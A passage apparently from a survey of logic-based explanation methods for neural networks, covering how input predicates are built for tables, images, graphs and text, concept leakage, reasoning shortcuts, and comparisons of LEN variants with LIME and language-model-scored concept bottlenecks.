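A and B get different predicates although they differ by only 3 points, while B and C differ by 37 points and get the same one. Any rule over these bands has to treat B and C alike, so if the risk of death starts to climb at 160, the rule gets one of them wrong. Narrower bands reduce the error, but they add columns to the truth table and leave fewer patients in each row.

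Separate columns also lose the order of the bands. "At least high" becomes "high ∨ very high", and the table doesn't record that "very high" is further from "normal" than "high" is. One of the ReLU network's formulas for death has five literals, two of which are "¬sapsi_first_LOW ∧ ¬sapsi_first_HIGH", where SAPS-I is a score for severity of illness. If the remaining band is "normal", as it is for other measurements in the data, those two literals together mean "normal". Nested predicates such as "above 140" and "above 180" would keep the order and express "at least high" in one literal, though "normal" would then take two.

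Fidelity doesn't measure the information lost by putting numbers into bands. The hospital black box and the LEN used the same features, so the formula could have matched both networks perfectly even if none of the three distinguished B from C. Measuring that loss would require comparing their accuracy with that of a model trained on the raw numbers.

Barbiero and colleagues also describe simple rescaling for features that aren't yet between 0 and 1. The most obvious version maps the lowest value in the data to 0 and the highest to 1, which puts the cut-off halfway between them. If recorded heart rates run from 30 to 230, "high heart rate" means above 130. If the one patient with 230 were removed and the highest remaining rate were 170, "high heart rate" would mean above 100, but the formula would look the same.

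Some information never becomes a predicate. For the hospital data, the same team removed the time series as well as the free text. A doctor might care a lot that a patient's blood pressure has been falling for six hours, and "falling blood pressure" would make a good predicate, but someone has to define it.

Good predicates can supply much of an explanation, as the data on democracies show. The μ network's formula for an electoral democracy joins five indices with AND: freedom of expression, freedom of association, clean elections, elected officials, and equality before the law. V-Dem computes its electoral democracy index from the first four of these plus the right to vote, and the researchers took their class labels from V-Dem's high-level indices. The LEN therefore recovered much of a definition that political scientists had already written. This is a good check on the method, but we can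 infer little from it about what a LEN would find in data that no expert had organized.

### Images: the price of a label

A concept predictor for photographs needs labelled examples. CUB contains about 3.7 million yes-or-no labels, one for each of 312 attributes in each of 11,788 photographs. The majority vote keeps an attribute for a species if annotators marked it in at least half of that species' photographs. Ciravegna and colleagues then dropped every attribute found in fewer than ten species, which left 108.

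The vote thus reduces the 3.7 million labels to 108 × 200 = 21,600 facts about species, which someone could have written down from a field guide without looking at a photograph. The vote can delete correct labels as well as add labels for wings that are out of shot. If most photographs of a species show it from behind, the vote may remove "white belly" even from the pictures that show the belly.

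The ten-species minimum removes rare attributes, presumably because a network can't learn them from so few examples. But rare attributes are the most useful for short rules, because if only one species in the collection had a certain feature, that species' formula would need only one literal.

A label can also be wrong for nearly a whole species. The μ network's ten-literal formula for the black-footed albatross includes "medium size", as does the ReLU network's formula. CUB defines "medium" as 9 to 16 inches (23 to 41 centimetres), but the bird is about 70 centimetres long. Photographs of birds over the open sea rarely contain anything to compare them with, so the annotators presumably guessed, and mostly guessed the same way. "Medium size" therefore helps to classify the photographs even though it is false of the species.

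### Graphs: columns learned from fragments

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms of a molecule joined by bonds. A graph neural network classifies graphs by repeatedly updating the numbers attached to each node using its neighbours' numbers. Graphs don't have fixed columns, because two molecules may contain different numbers of atoms and the atoms have no particular order.

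*Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2022) introduces GLGExplainer, a method for explaining an already trained graph network. It learns the input predicates from the data and passes them to an entropy-based LEN.

1. An existing tool, PGExplainer, scores how much each edge matters to the network's answer. Keeping the important edges leaves one or more connected fragments of each graph.
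2. A small graph network turns each fragment into ten numbers, which place it as a point in a ten-dimensional space.
3. The program learns a few prototypes, which are points in the same space, and assigns each fragment to the nearest one.
4. For each graph, column *i* is true if at least one of its fragments belongs to prototype *i*.
5. A LEN learns to reproduce the original network's answers from these columns and yields a formula for each class.
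6. A person looks at typical fragments for each prototype and gives it a name.

Nobody labels anything before training, and the fragments come from the data, so a prototype for molecules corresponds to pieces of real molecules. The researchers tested the method in 2022 on three collections. One consists of artificial graphs with added shapes, one of 4,337 molecules that do or don't cause mutations, and one of contact networks from a hospital, where the task is to tell whether the person at the centre is a doctor or a nurse. Apart from the number of prototypes, the figures are percentages on test data:

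| Data | Prototypes | LEN agrees with graph network | Formulas match true classes | Concept purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 6 | 96 | 96 | 87 |
| Molecules | 2 | 81 | 79 | 100 |
| Hospital contacts | 4 | 85 | 85 | 78 |

Concept purity measures how far the fragments assigned to one prototype share the same pattern. The column "LEN agrees with graph network" shows what Azzolin and colleagues call fidelity. It differs from the fidelity reported earlier for LENs because it compares the two networks without using the formula.

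The shapes experiment produced the most convincing explanation. A graph belongs to class 1 if it contains exactly two of three shapes: a house, a grid and a wheel. The graph network wrongly put every training graph that contained all three in class 1. GLGExplainer's formula for class 1 also included the clause for all three shapes, so it reproduced the network's mistake instead of the correct rule.

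For the molecules, the formula reduces to "mutagenic ↔ nitro group", which matches well-known chemistry. But chemists also associate mutations with three or more fused rings. The formula has no predicate for rings because there are only two prototypes, one for nitro groups and one for everything else. The LEN's predictions differed from the graph network's on 19% of the test molecules, and we can't tell from the formula alone whether rings contributed to those differences.

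Azzolin and colleagues chose the number of prototypes by trying several. On the shapes, two prototypes gave 93% agreement with the graph network but only 42% purity, while six gave 95% agreement and 84% purity. Lumping several shapes into one column therefore lowers agreement only slightly, so choosing the number by agreement alone could produce predicates that nobody can name.

The method also depends on PGExplainer picking out the right edges. If the fragments it extracts contain no pattern that separates the classes, the LEN can't imitate the network.

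### Letting a model propose the concepts

For photographs, the closest idea to these fragments comes from an earlier paper, *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues, 2019). Its method cuts images into patches, clusters the patches by a network's internal activity, and measures how much each cluster matters to a class. Ciravegna and colleagues had this paper in mind when they hoped for concepts that would take less work to obtain. A person still has to look at each cluster and name it, for example by labelling a cluster of striped patches "stripes".

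Later methods use language models for that job. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Das and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3 which features matter for recognizing each class, what commonly appears around it, and which broader categories it belongs to. After filtering the answers, they scored each concept in each photograph with CLIP, a model trained on captioned images that rates how well a piece of text fits an image. They then trained a layer on top of an ordinary network so that the layer's outputs followed CLIP's scores. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, their model used no concept labels from people and classified about 72% of test images correctly, compared with 76% for the ordinary network.

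The question about surroundings would put "snow" on the list for "wolf", which would help somebody looking for faults. The scores are harder to trust, because the score for "webbed feet" now measures whatever CLIP associates with the phrase. If the phrase appears in CLIP's training captions mostly with pictures of ponds, a sparrow beside a pond may score high.

*Concepts from Representations* (2026) objects that lists from people or language models usually take no account of the training images or of what the image encoder can distinguish. It reverses the order by finding the features first and naming them afterwards. The tool for finding them is a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites another model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. If *z* is the list of numbers that CLIP computes for an image, the autoencoder looks for

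*z* ≈ *Vu*,

where each column of *V* is a feature and *u* contains the amount of each feature in the image, with nearly all the amounts at zero. For each feature, the program collects the images with the highest amounts, and a model that reads both images and text describes what they show. A language model then scores the candidate descriptions and keeps those that are visible, help to tell classes apart and don't describe the background.

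Filtering out names that describe backgrounds could do harm. Suppose a feature responds to snow and the classifier uses it to recognize wolves. "Snow" is the correct name, but the filter is designed to remove it. If the feature is named "grey fur" instead, because most of its top images show wolves, the resulting logical rule looks sensible and hides the classifier's reliance on snow, which "snow ∧ tree ↔ wolf" exposes.

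*Concept-SAE* (2025) keeps a list of predefined concepts and lets the autoencoder find others. A vision-language model labels whether each predefined concept is present in an image, and further automatic annotation marks where. A separate module learns to predict the concept's presence and location from the hidden activity of the model under study. The locations can help reveal errors like the one Saralajew and colleagues found, where a model computed its wing and tail scores from the head. The error is visible if the module places "wing" on the head, but even when the location is correct, the presence score may still rely on something else in the picture.

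Sparse autoencoders produce many more features than a readable formula can hold. *AnyBottle* (2026) selects from them with the help of a black-box teacher trained on the same image or text encoder. Each round adds the concept that best accounts for the bottleneck's current failures on inputs where its predictions differ from the teacher's. The bottleneck is also trained to predict from any initial part of the resulting list, so an easy photograph might need the first five concepts and a hard one the first 30. Across six image and two text data sets, the paper reports using fewer concepts than other annotation-free methods, with accuracy close to the teacher's. The method shortens the list but doesn't settle what each feature should be called.

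Some of what the model uses may have no name, however people obtain the names. *Concept frustration* (2026) divides the concepts behind a task into known and unknown ones. A bottleneck can use only the known concepts, so it may be less accurate than a black box when the task depends heavily on unknown ones. A sparse autoencoder can also pick up unknown concepts, but it learns its features without regard to the task, so many of them may be irrelevant to the class.

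A LEN built on autoencoder features would also need a cut-off for each feature. The values in *u* have no natural upper limit, so 0.5 has no special meaning.

### Predicates made from hidden neurons

Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *NEUROLOGIC*, choose such cut-offs from the data. Their method skips the list of concepts and builds predicates directly from the neurons of a trained network. For a class and a neuron, the program tries different thresholds *t* and keeps the one with the highest

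purity(*t*) = share of the class at or above *t* + share of the other inputs below *t*.

This purity describes a single neuron, whereas GLGExplainer's describes a cluster of fragments. If a neuron's activation reaches the threshold on 90% of the sad tweets in a collection and falls short of it on 80% of the others, its purity is 1.7. A neuron that responds equally to every class scores 1, and one that separates the class perfectly scores 2. The neurons with the highest purity for a class become its hidden predicates, each meaning "neuron *j* is at or above *t*".

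The program then builds a DNF formula from the patterns in the class's training examples, much as LEN extraction does. Neurons with imperfect purity also respond to other classes, so Geng and colleagues next train a decision tree on the predicates to get a shorter rule that separates the classes better.

They compared this in 2025 with CGXplain, which extracts rules layer by layer, on four small tables. One is an artificial XOR problem, two concern breast cancer, and one concerns signals from a telescope:

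| Data | Fidelity: NeuroLogic | Fidelity: CGXplain | Clauses × average length: NeuroLogic | Clauses × average length: CGXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 90.3% | 92.4% | 10.8 × 6.8 | 3.6 × 10.4 |
| Hormone receptors | 92.7% | 94.7% | 5.8 × 3.7 | 5.9 × 21.8 |
| Tumour type | 92.0% | 89.1% | 3.6 × 2.7 | 5.2 × 27.8 |
| Telescope | 90.8% | 91.5% | 6.0 × 3.6 | 7.4 × 11.6 |

NeuroLogic's clauses are much shorter, and its fidelity is about the same. It also ran faster on all four tasks, taking 2 seconds instead of 285 on the tumour types. The XOR result is less impressive compared with the true rule, which has two clauses of two literals. The tumour data are a weak test of accuracy because only 8.7% of the patients have the rarer type, so always predicting the more common type would be right 91.3% of the time. NeuroLogic's rules were right 90.7% of the time, the best result of the four methods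 compared.

The larger test used DistilBERT, a language model with about 66 million weights, already trained to sort tweets into anger, joy, optimism and sadness. Rules built on its first layer classified 38.9% of the tweets correctly, and rules built on its sixth and last layer classified 80.58% correctly, compared with 80.59% for the model itself. The last layer's rules have 114 clauses in total, with about four to six predicates each.

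The rules and the model each misclassify about 19.4% of the tweets, but similar accuracy doesn't mean that the rules copy the model. If they failed on entirely different tweets, they would disagree on almost 39% of the total. Only a direct comparison of their answers would establish the rules' fidelity to the model.

The rules are also unreadable at this stage, for the same reason as the rule about pixels. "Neuron 212 is at or above 0.7" is either true or false, but means nothing to a reader. Geng and colleagues therefore add a step called grounding, which links each hidden predicate to something people know. For tables, they train a decision tree to predict from the original columns when the predicate is true. For tweets, they mask a word and check whether a predicate or clause that was true becomes false.

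Masking one word at a time can miss a real dependence. If a tweet contains both "sad" and "depressed" and either is enough to activate the neuron, masking either one alone leaves the predicate true, so the test would detect no dependence on either word.

Translating the rules from neurons into words seems to make them much less accurate. The word-based rules for sadness reached an F1 score of 0.50, compared with 0.30 for a standard dictionary of emotional words. The comparison doesn't include an F1 score for sadness before grounding, but the original rules sorted four emotions with 81% accuracy, so they must have scored far above 0.50 on most classes. The researchers call general grounding a challenge for the whole field. NeuroLogic can extract rules without named inputs, but the predicates in those rules still have to be named afterwards.

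### When a score carries more than its name

Even when a concept predictor is trained on good labels, its scores can each carry more than one yes-or-no fact. Suppose the score for "black wings" tends to be 0.95 for crows and 0.75 for ravens because the predictor also responds partly to beaks. Both scores count as "true", but a label predictor that receives the numbers can separate the species by checking whether the score exceeds 0.85. This is an example of concept leakage, where a concept's score carries information that the concept's name doesn't cover.

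Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They tested whether a label predictor could tell odd digits from even ones using scores for only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on images of the other eight digits. Both concepts are false for all of those images, so the scores should be useless, but the label predictor did clearly better than guessing.

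An entropy network or μ network can use leakage in the same way, since it computes with the scores. The formula extracted from it can't, because extraction rounds the scores. Leakage into a LEN therefore lowers the formula's fidelity, because the network distinguishes inputs that the formula treats alike. Azzolin and colleagues found a very similar problem with GLGExplainer, though they don't call it leakage. When they gave the LEN the exact degree to which each fragment belonged to each prototype, the LEN imitated the graph network well, but the formulas didn't. When they instead assigned each fragment wholly to its nearest prototype before passing it to the LEN, the formulas' score more than doubled and matched the LEN's. They suspect that the LEN had been using the fragments' exact positions, which no predicate expressed.

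Rounding the scores before they reach the label predictor is the simplest remedy, and Debot and colleagues applied it to all the concept-based models in their comparison. Rounding lowers accuracy if the named concepts don't contain enough information for the task. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, proposed a side channel to carry the missing information, so that the named concepts don't have to. But some of the decision then depends on unnamed numbers, and a LEN could not give readable rules for them.

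Rounding alone doesn't fully solve the problem either. Eight true-or-false columns allow 2⁸ = 256 patterns, enough to give each of 200 species its own code. If the concept predictor and the label predictor train together, with little weight on the concept labels, training could turn eight columns with names like "hooked bill" into such a code. Every formula would then have perfect fidelity and at most eight literals, within the supposed limit of nine terms. Training the concept predictor first, on the concept labels alone, removes the incentive to form such a code, but it requires the labels that the methods above were meant to avoid.

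### When the rules hold but the meanings are wrong

D'Avila Garcez and Odense warn about reasoning shortcuts, in which a concept takes on a different meaning altogether. This goes further than leakage, where "black wings" still roughly means black wings. Shortcuts can arise when a system learns concepts only from their consequences, such as when it learns to read digits given only their sums.

Marconato, Teso and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, analyse such cases. Suppose the system knows how to add, and the training data contain only two kinds of example: an image of 0 with an image of 1, labelled "1", and an image of 0 with an image of 2, labelled "2". Two readings of the images fit:

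| Image | Intended reading | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |

Under the shortcut, the sums are 1 + 0 = 1 and 1 + 1 = 2, so the system gets every training example right and follows the rules of addition. It makes an error only on a new combination, such as an image of 1 with an image of 2, for which it answers 0 + 1 = 1 instead of 3.

More varied data can rule out the shortcut. A single example of two zeros with the label "0" forces the model to read the image of 0 as 0, which determines the other two readings. If the data contain every digit paired with itself, every reading is fixed, because twice the reading has to equal twice the digit. The Deep Concept Reasoner's 97.4% on digit sums is therefore less likely to depend on such a shortcut, provided that its training pairs were varied enough.

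In driving scenes, a pedestrian and a red light both mean "stop", so a system that learns only from the correct action has no reason to tell them apart. Marconato and colleagues found that systems trained on dashcam footage with traffic rules could predict actions reasonably well while getting many of the concepts wrong. A formula such as "red light ∨ pedestrian → stop" would still hold for the system's answers even if it confused the two. But if someone reused the same concepts in an ambulance that may pass red lights with care, the system could mistake a pedestrian for a red light and kill them.

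The remedies they examine all limit the meanings that the concepts can take and still work. Developers can label some of the concepts directly, train on several tasks that use the same concepts in different ways, require the system to reconstruct the image from its concepts, or process each object separately so that one can't stand in for another. Which remedy is enough depends on the rules and the data, but direct labels are the most dependable when it is practical to collect them.

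A follow-up by Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, addresses the remaining cases by training several networks to satisfy the same rules with different concepts. Where the networks predict different concepts for an image, the system reports low confidence in the concept, even if they all predict the same action. For the pedestrian and the red light, the networks would split between the two readings, so the developers would know which concept to label.

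## What do word-based rules capture and miss in text?

Text seems to avoid most of this labelling. "The message contains the word 'refund'" is true or false of every email, and a program can check it with a simple search. A collection with 10,000 different words gives 10,000 columns that already have readable names. No concept predictor is needed, which avoids errors such as mistaking a pedestrian for a red light.

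Text is convenient because its words already name the inputs, but these methods can also handle other kinds of data. The first LEN studies used tables and images, and Azzolin and colleagues used graphs.

A reader can easily take a condition such as "contains 'refund'" to mean more than it does. It is true of "I don't want a refund" and false of "please send my money back". Deciding what counts as a word also takes care. A program that strips punctuation turns "C#" into "C" and ".NET" into "net", which would ruin many rules about programming languages.

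### Rules for programming questions

*Extending Logic Explained Networks to Text Classification* (Jain, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2022) uses a single data set, StackSample, which contains 10% of the questions and answers on the programming site Stack Overflow. The task is to predict a question's tags, such as "python" or "java", and a question can have several. The entropy network receives word scores computed with TF-IDF, which gives higher scores to words that are frequent in one text but rare in the rest of the collection.

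These scores still have to be converted to true or false, and the paper gives 0.5 only as an example cut-off. With a cut-off that high, a word that occurs once in a long question could count as absent.

Text also produces a lot of negations. If a question uses 80 of the 10,000 words, its full AND-clause has 80 plain literals and 9,920 negated ones. The entropy layer removes most of them, but a word that matters to a class keeps its column even for questions that don't contain it. In one example, somebody asks which .NET collection to use, without mentioning C#. The network correctly predicts the tag "C#", and the ordinary extraction method explains this with

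¬C# ∧ .NET.

The clause is true of the question, but the absence of the word "C#" is not a good reason to tag the question "C#". The entropy layer measures how much a word matters to a class, but not whether its presence or absence in this text counts for or against the prediction.

Jain and colleagues' variant, LENp, finds out by changing the text:

1. Extract the ordinary clause for the prediction.
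2. Flip one of its literals, by deleting a word that is present or adding one that is absent.
3. Run the model again. If the tag has become more probable, call the literal "bad" and drop it. If the tag has become less probable, call the literal "good".
4. Do the same for the other literals, each time starting from the original text, and join the good ones with AND.

Suppose the model gives "C#" a probability of 0.70 for the question about .NET. Adding the word "C#" might raise this to 0.95, so "¬C#" is bad. Deleting ".NET" might lower it to 0.10, so ".NET" is good and becomes the whole explanation. Anchors, the older rule method, uses a similar test, but Jain and colleagues note that its rules mention only words that are present. LENp can also report that a missing word contributed to the prediction.

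In the paper's description, a literal stays if flipping it changes nothing, but the pseudocode drops it. When either of two words is enough for the prediction, like "sad" and "depressed" in the earlier masking example, the pseudocode would drop both and return an empty explanation.

To explain a whole class, LENp uses the exhaustive search for clauses described earlier. This is practical because there are normally only three to ten clauses to choose from.

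### LIME on the same kind of text

LIME is the obvious alternative to Logic Explained Networks because it also uses the words in a text to explain a classifier's decision. Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, describe a simplified version that deletes a few randomly chosen words from the text, repeats this to get thousands of altered copies, and fits a simple model that predicts the classifier's answers from the remaining words. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) explains that LIME also gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original.

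A weighted sum can misrepresent even a two-word text. Take a classifier that scores a text 1 if it contains "good" without "not", and 0 otherwise. For "not good", deleting words gives four possible texts:

| Text | Classifier | Best weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| good | 1 | 0.75 |
| not good | 0 | 0.25 |
| not | 0 | −0.25 |
| (empty) | 0 | 0.25 |

If all four texts count equally, the best-fitting weights are +0.5 for "good" and −0.5 for "not", with a constant of 0.25. The signs are sensible, but a reader can't tell from the weights that "not" matters only when "good" is also present. The rule "good ∧ ¬not" matches the classifier on all four texts. So rules over words can capture some combinations that word scores miss.

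Another problem is that LIME's explanations vary because it samples altered copies of a text at random. Burger and colleagues kept the texts and classifiers (BERT and two related language models) the same, but varied the number of copies from 1,000 to 7,000 and compared the resulting explanations with those from the default 5,000. Average similarity was 82% and 84% on two collections of texts and 71.5% on the third, a set of IMDB film reviews. Explanations differed more for longer texts, probably because LIME must estimate the effects of more words from the same number of copies.

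They leave the cause open, but *OptiLIME* (2020) attributes most of the instability to the random sampling. *S-LIME* (2021) reports a similar result for a table of breast cancer data. The researchers explained one prediction 100 times, each time with 1,000 altered inputs, and kept the five most important features. Only three features appeared consistently. Using more altered inputs helps, but the classifier has to process each one, and nobody knows in advance how many will be enough.

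### Testing the explanations

To compare the methods, Jain and colleagues had each of them explain the same random forest. The LEN was therefore a surrogate for another model here. Explaining all of the roughly 15,000 tags would have taken too long, so they used three: C#, Java and Python. They ran LIME both with and without dividing the word scores into bands:

| Method | Faithfulness (lower is better) | Sensitivity (lower is better) | Weaker bias found | Stronger bias found |
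|---|---|---|---|---|
| LENp | 0.05 | 0 | 80% | 95% |
| Ordinary LEN | 0.50 | 0 | 10% | 55% |
| LIME, with bands | 0.44 | 1.40 | 5% | 25% |
| LIME, without bands | 0.39 | 1.40 | 0% | 0% |

The faithfulness test alters the words in an explanation, starting with the one ranked most important, and averages the probability the model gives the tag after each alteration. If the probabilities after three alterations are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the score is 0.125. If a worse ranking gives 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, the score is 0.575. An explanation with "¬C#" near the top scores badly, because altering that literal means adding "C#", which makes the tag *more* probable.

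LENp's large lead is less impressive than it looks, because the test measures how far altering literals lowers the probability, and LENp keeps only literals whose alteration lowers it. But the ordinary method's clauses scored worse than both versions of LIME, which shows that they were a poor guide to the random forest's decisions.

The sensitivity test changes each word score by at most 0.02 and measures how much the explanation changes. Such a small change will rarely affect a LEN that cuts its inputs at a threshold. LIME draws a new random sample every time, so its explanation would probably differ slightly even if the scores stayed the same. The test also bears little resemblance to editing a text, which adds or removes whole words. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that larger changes would alter the LEN's explanations too.

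The last two columns show the results of a test in which the researchers added two meaningless features to the training questions. Each feature appeared in 30% of the questions tagged C# (35% for the stronger bias) but only 5% of the others. The researchers checked whether the explanation for the whole class mentioned these features. For LIME, they used SP-LIME, which selects a set of individual explanations to represent the model. Over 20 runs, LENp detected the added features far more often than LIME did.

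Choosing clauses by their accuracy tends to hide a model's faults, as noted earlier, but here it may have helped expose one. The researchers deliberately chose models that did better on validation data than on test data, which suggests that the validation questions also contained the planted features. A clause that mentioned those features would then have raised accuracy on the validation data, so LENp would have been more likely to keep it. With clean validation data, LENp might have dropped the clause.

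Jain and colleagues also tested the LEN as a standalone classifier. It did only slightly worse than an almost identical ordinary network, but XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, beat both on every measure.

### A survey of 26 readers

Most tests of LENs involve no human readers, so Jain and colleagues' survey is valuable even though it is small. They recruited 26 students and researchers from several universities. Thirteen had experience in machine learning, ten in computer science and three in neither.

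The respondents first saw a sample question with its predicted tag and an explanation from each method, and rated how easy the explanations were to understand. LIME's average rating was slightly higher, but the difference was too small to rank the methods.

Next, they saw explanations of a classifier that had wrongly learned to associate the word "add" with C#, because the researchers had inserted "add" at random into half of the C# training questions. The respondents had to name the word the classifier should ignore. Finally, they compared explanations of two classifiers, one trained on noisier data, and had to pick the classifier that would work better on new questions.

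| Task | Correct with LIME | Correct with LENp |
|---|---|---|
| Find the misleading word | 16 of 26 | 22 of 26 |
| Pick the better classifier | 13 of 26 | 19 of 26 |

With LIME, the respondents did no better than chance at choosing between the classifiers. The difference between the methods is six people in each task. Since the same people used both methods, this difference would be significant at the 5% level in a standard paired test only if nobody did better with LIME than with LENp.

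The survey suggests that rules help most when people need to understand a whole class. But it doesn't isolate the effect of logical notation, because the two methods could select different words as well as present them differently. A fairer test would show people the same words as a formula and as a list of scores. Jain and colleagues want to survey more people without a technical background.

### The same words in a different order

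Jain and colleagues left out models that read words in sequence because LENs need concepts as inputs. Their results therefore can't show how much a rule loses by ignoring word order, which matters a great deal for the models people now use for text.

Compare two short reviews:

- "Good, not bad."
- "Bad, not good."

Both reviews consist of the words "good", "bad" and "not", each used once. Every column of the truth table has the same value for both, so any formula over these columns gives them the same answer. If the first review is positive and the second negative, the formula gets one of them wrong, however long it is and however well the network trains. Counting the words doesn't help, because the counts are also the same.

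Adding predicates for pairs of neighbouring words lets a rule separate the two reviews, because the first contains "not bad" and the second contains "not good". However, 10,000 words can form 100 million ordered pairs. A collection with a million words of running text has fewer than a million neighbouring pairs, so at least 99% of the pair predicates would be false for every document. A program can delete those predicates, but many of the remaining pairs will occur only once or twice, which is too little evidence for a reliable rule.

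Pairs can't separate every difference in meaning either:

- "The food was good but the service was bad."
- "The service was good but the food was bad."

These sentences have the same words and the same eight neighbouring pairs, but one means that the customer liked the food and the other means the opposite. Groups of three words would distinguish them, because only the first contains "food was good". But there are a trillion possible groups of three, and a rule based on "food was good" would still miss "the food was really very good".

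Different words can also mean the same thing. A rule for complaints might need "refund ∨ refunds ∨ reimbursement ∨ (money ∧ back)", and the last clause would also accept "I'm back and I've brought the money". Each extra clause makes the formula longer without adding a new idea. This matters less for Stack Overflow tags, because a programmer who asks about Python usually writes "Python". Word-based rules should work best for identifying topics with distinctive vocabulary and worst for judging what the writer thinks.

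### Asking a language model instead

De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues argue in *Self-supervised Interpretable Concept-based Models for Text Classification* (2024) that words such as "good" and "bad" are hard to interpret because nearby words such as "not" can change their meaning. They replace the words with broader concepts, such as "good food" and "good service", and use a language model to judge whether each concept applies. These two concepts separate sentences about food from those about service.

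Their system uses one language model, Mixtral 8x7B, for three jobs. It suggests the concepts, decides which ones apply to each text, and supplies a list of numbers that represents the text. One version then writes a rule for each text in the same way as the Deep Concept Reasoner, such as

good food ∧ good service → good restaurant.

For a collection of texts about depression, the model proposed six concepts: self-deprecation, loss of interest, hopelessness, sleep disturbances, appetite changes and fatigue. Six true-or-false concepts allow only 64 combinations, so a truth table over them would be far easier to handle than one over thousands of words.

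Predicates need careful naming when a text may not mention a subject. *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) lets a concept such as "food" be positive, negative or unknown. A logical rule needs at least two predicates to distinguish these three values, because "¬good food" is true both of a review that complains about the food and of one that never mentions it.

Other systems obtain their concepts in similar ways. Text Bottleneck Models use GPT-4 to infer concepts without human labels, according to *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025). That paper uses simple adjectives as concepts for recognizing hate speech and replies to it, arguing that language models can judge adjectives well and that free descriptions lack a standard format. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) criticizes many such systems for relying on fixed or machine-proposed lists,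 or on a single layer of concepts near the output.

De Santis and colleagues found that using concepts reduced accuracy very little on three collections with human concept labels: restaurant reviews, drug reviews and Italian texts labelled with emotions. All versions of their system performed about as well as a network without concepts, which was never the best model in the comparison. But the part of the system that writes the rules also receives a list of numbers for each concept, so the result doesn't prove that the true-or-false concepts contain enough information by themselves.

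*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) also reports accuracy comparable to that of black-box models. Its method finds concepts in the text without a prepared list and uses two commercial language models to assess whether people would understand them. The paper also reports better results than earlier concept methods in user studies, which is reassuring because the language models' assessments alone would be weak evidence.

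### The scorer is a black box too

Anyone can check whether a review contains the word "refund". But whether "the customer is dissatisfied" applies to the review depends on the output of a language model with billions of weights. That output may change when the developers reword the question or switch to a newer model, so the same rule may then accept different texts.

A language model could also label a concept based on a review's general tone. If it marks "good food" as true because the whole review is enthusiastic, rather than because of what it says about the food, then the rule "good food → good restaurant" is close to circular.

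One published method makes this more likely. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024), ChatGPT proposes a set of concepts for each class, and another model scores how closely each text matches each concept. A correction step then changes the scores before training:

corrected score = score, if it is positive and the concept belongs to the text's true class; otherwise 0.

A negative review that reads "the food was great but the waiter insulted us" might score 0.6 for "great food", a concept proposed for positive reviews, and 0.7 for "rude staff", one proposed for negative reviews. The correction changes the 0.6 to 0 and keeps the 0.7. The concept layer is then trained to give this review a score of 0 for "great food", although the review praises the food. Such targets should help the classifier find the right class, but they make the concept scores a less accurate measure of what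 the concepts' names describe.

Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, try to measure how reliable these machine-made labels are. Their method estimates each label's uncertainty with a statistical guarantee and accounts for that uncertainty in training. This should reduce the effect of unreliable labels, but a user still can't see why the language model gave a particular answer.

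Another approach is to ask smaller questions. Butler and Afolabi (2026), in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, have a language model define features and then revise them over several rounds. The revisions are based on the remaining errors, how often each feature applies to each class, and the effect of removing it. The revised features scored 2.9 percentage points higher on average than a set written in one attempt. On two of three tasks, they also beat a language model that classified the inputs directly.

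On one task, judging credit risk, the language model alone was right 50.7% of the time, about as often as by chance, and strongly favoured one answer, while the evolved features gave balanced predictions. So a language model that can't make a decision itself may still supply useful evidence for one. Butler and Afolabi call the resulting decision logic "fully auditable", which fairly describes how the features combine, but not how a language model judges each one.

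### From judgements to formulas

Many of these systems end in weights instead of a logical formula. *RLIE* (2025) starts with rules in ordinary language and asks a language model whether each one holds for a text. If *r*ⱼ is 1 when rule *j* holds and 0 when it doesn't, a standard way to combine the answers is

probability of "yes" = σ(β₀ + Σⱼ βⱼ*r*ⱼ),

where σ is the sigmoid and training sets the weights β. Suppose a program looks for complaints with two rules. "The writer wants their money back" has a weight of 2, "the writer praises the product" has a weight of −1.5, and β₀ is −1:

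| Wants money back | Praises product | Probability of complaint |
|---|---|---|
| true | false | 0.73 |
| true | true | 0.38 |
| false | false | 0.27 |
| false | true | 0.08 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, this is exactly "wants money back ∧ ¬praises product". The truth-table method can therefore turn such a model into logic, and a LEN could replace the weighted sum. But with many rules, the truth table would again need pruning.

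*Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) keeps the individual rules separate. A language model receives one document and one rule at a time, and either reports that the rule applies or abstains. The documents include contracts, reviews of scientific papers, and hospital discharge summaries, the kind of medical text that the first LEN study deleted. This approach can be expensive, since checking 20 rules against 10,000 summaries takes 200,000 calls to the model.

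A language model can also write the predicates without having to judge them. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (2026) describes CLIPPER, a system in which a language model writes rules as computer code that an ordinary program can then run. The paper reports that CLIPPER's rules are better than or competitive with those of SLIPPER, an older rule-learning program, for tables, and better by large margins for text.

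Code can express word order without a hundred million columns. For example, a rule could test whether "not" appears up to three words before "good". It would accept "not very good" and reject "good, not bad", and anyone who reads code could check why. It would also wrongly accept "not only good but cheap", but someone could find the mistake in the code and correct it.

### Can rules explain generated text?

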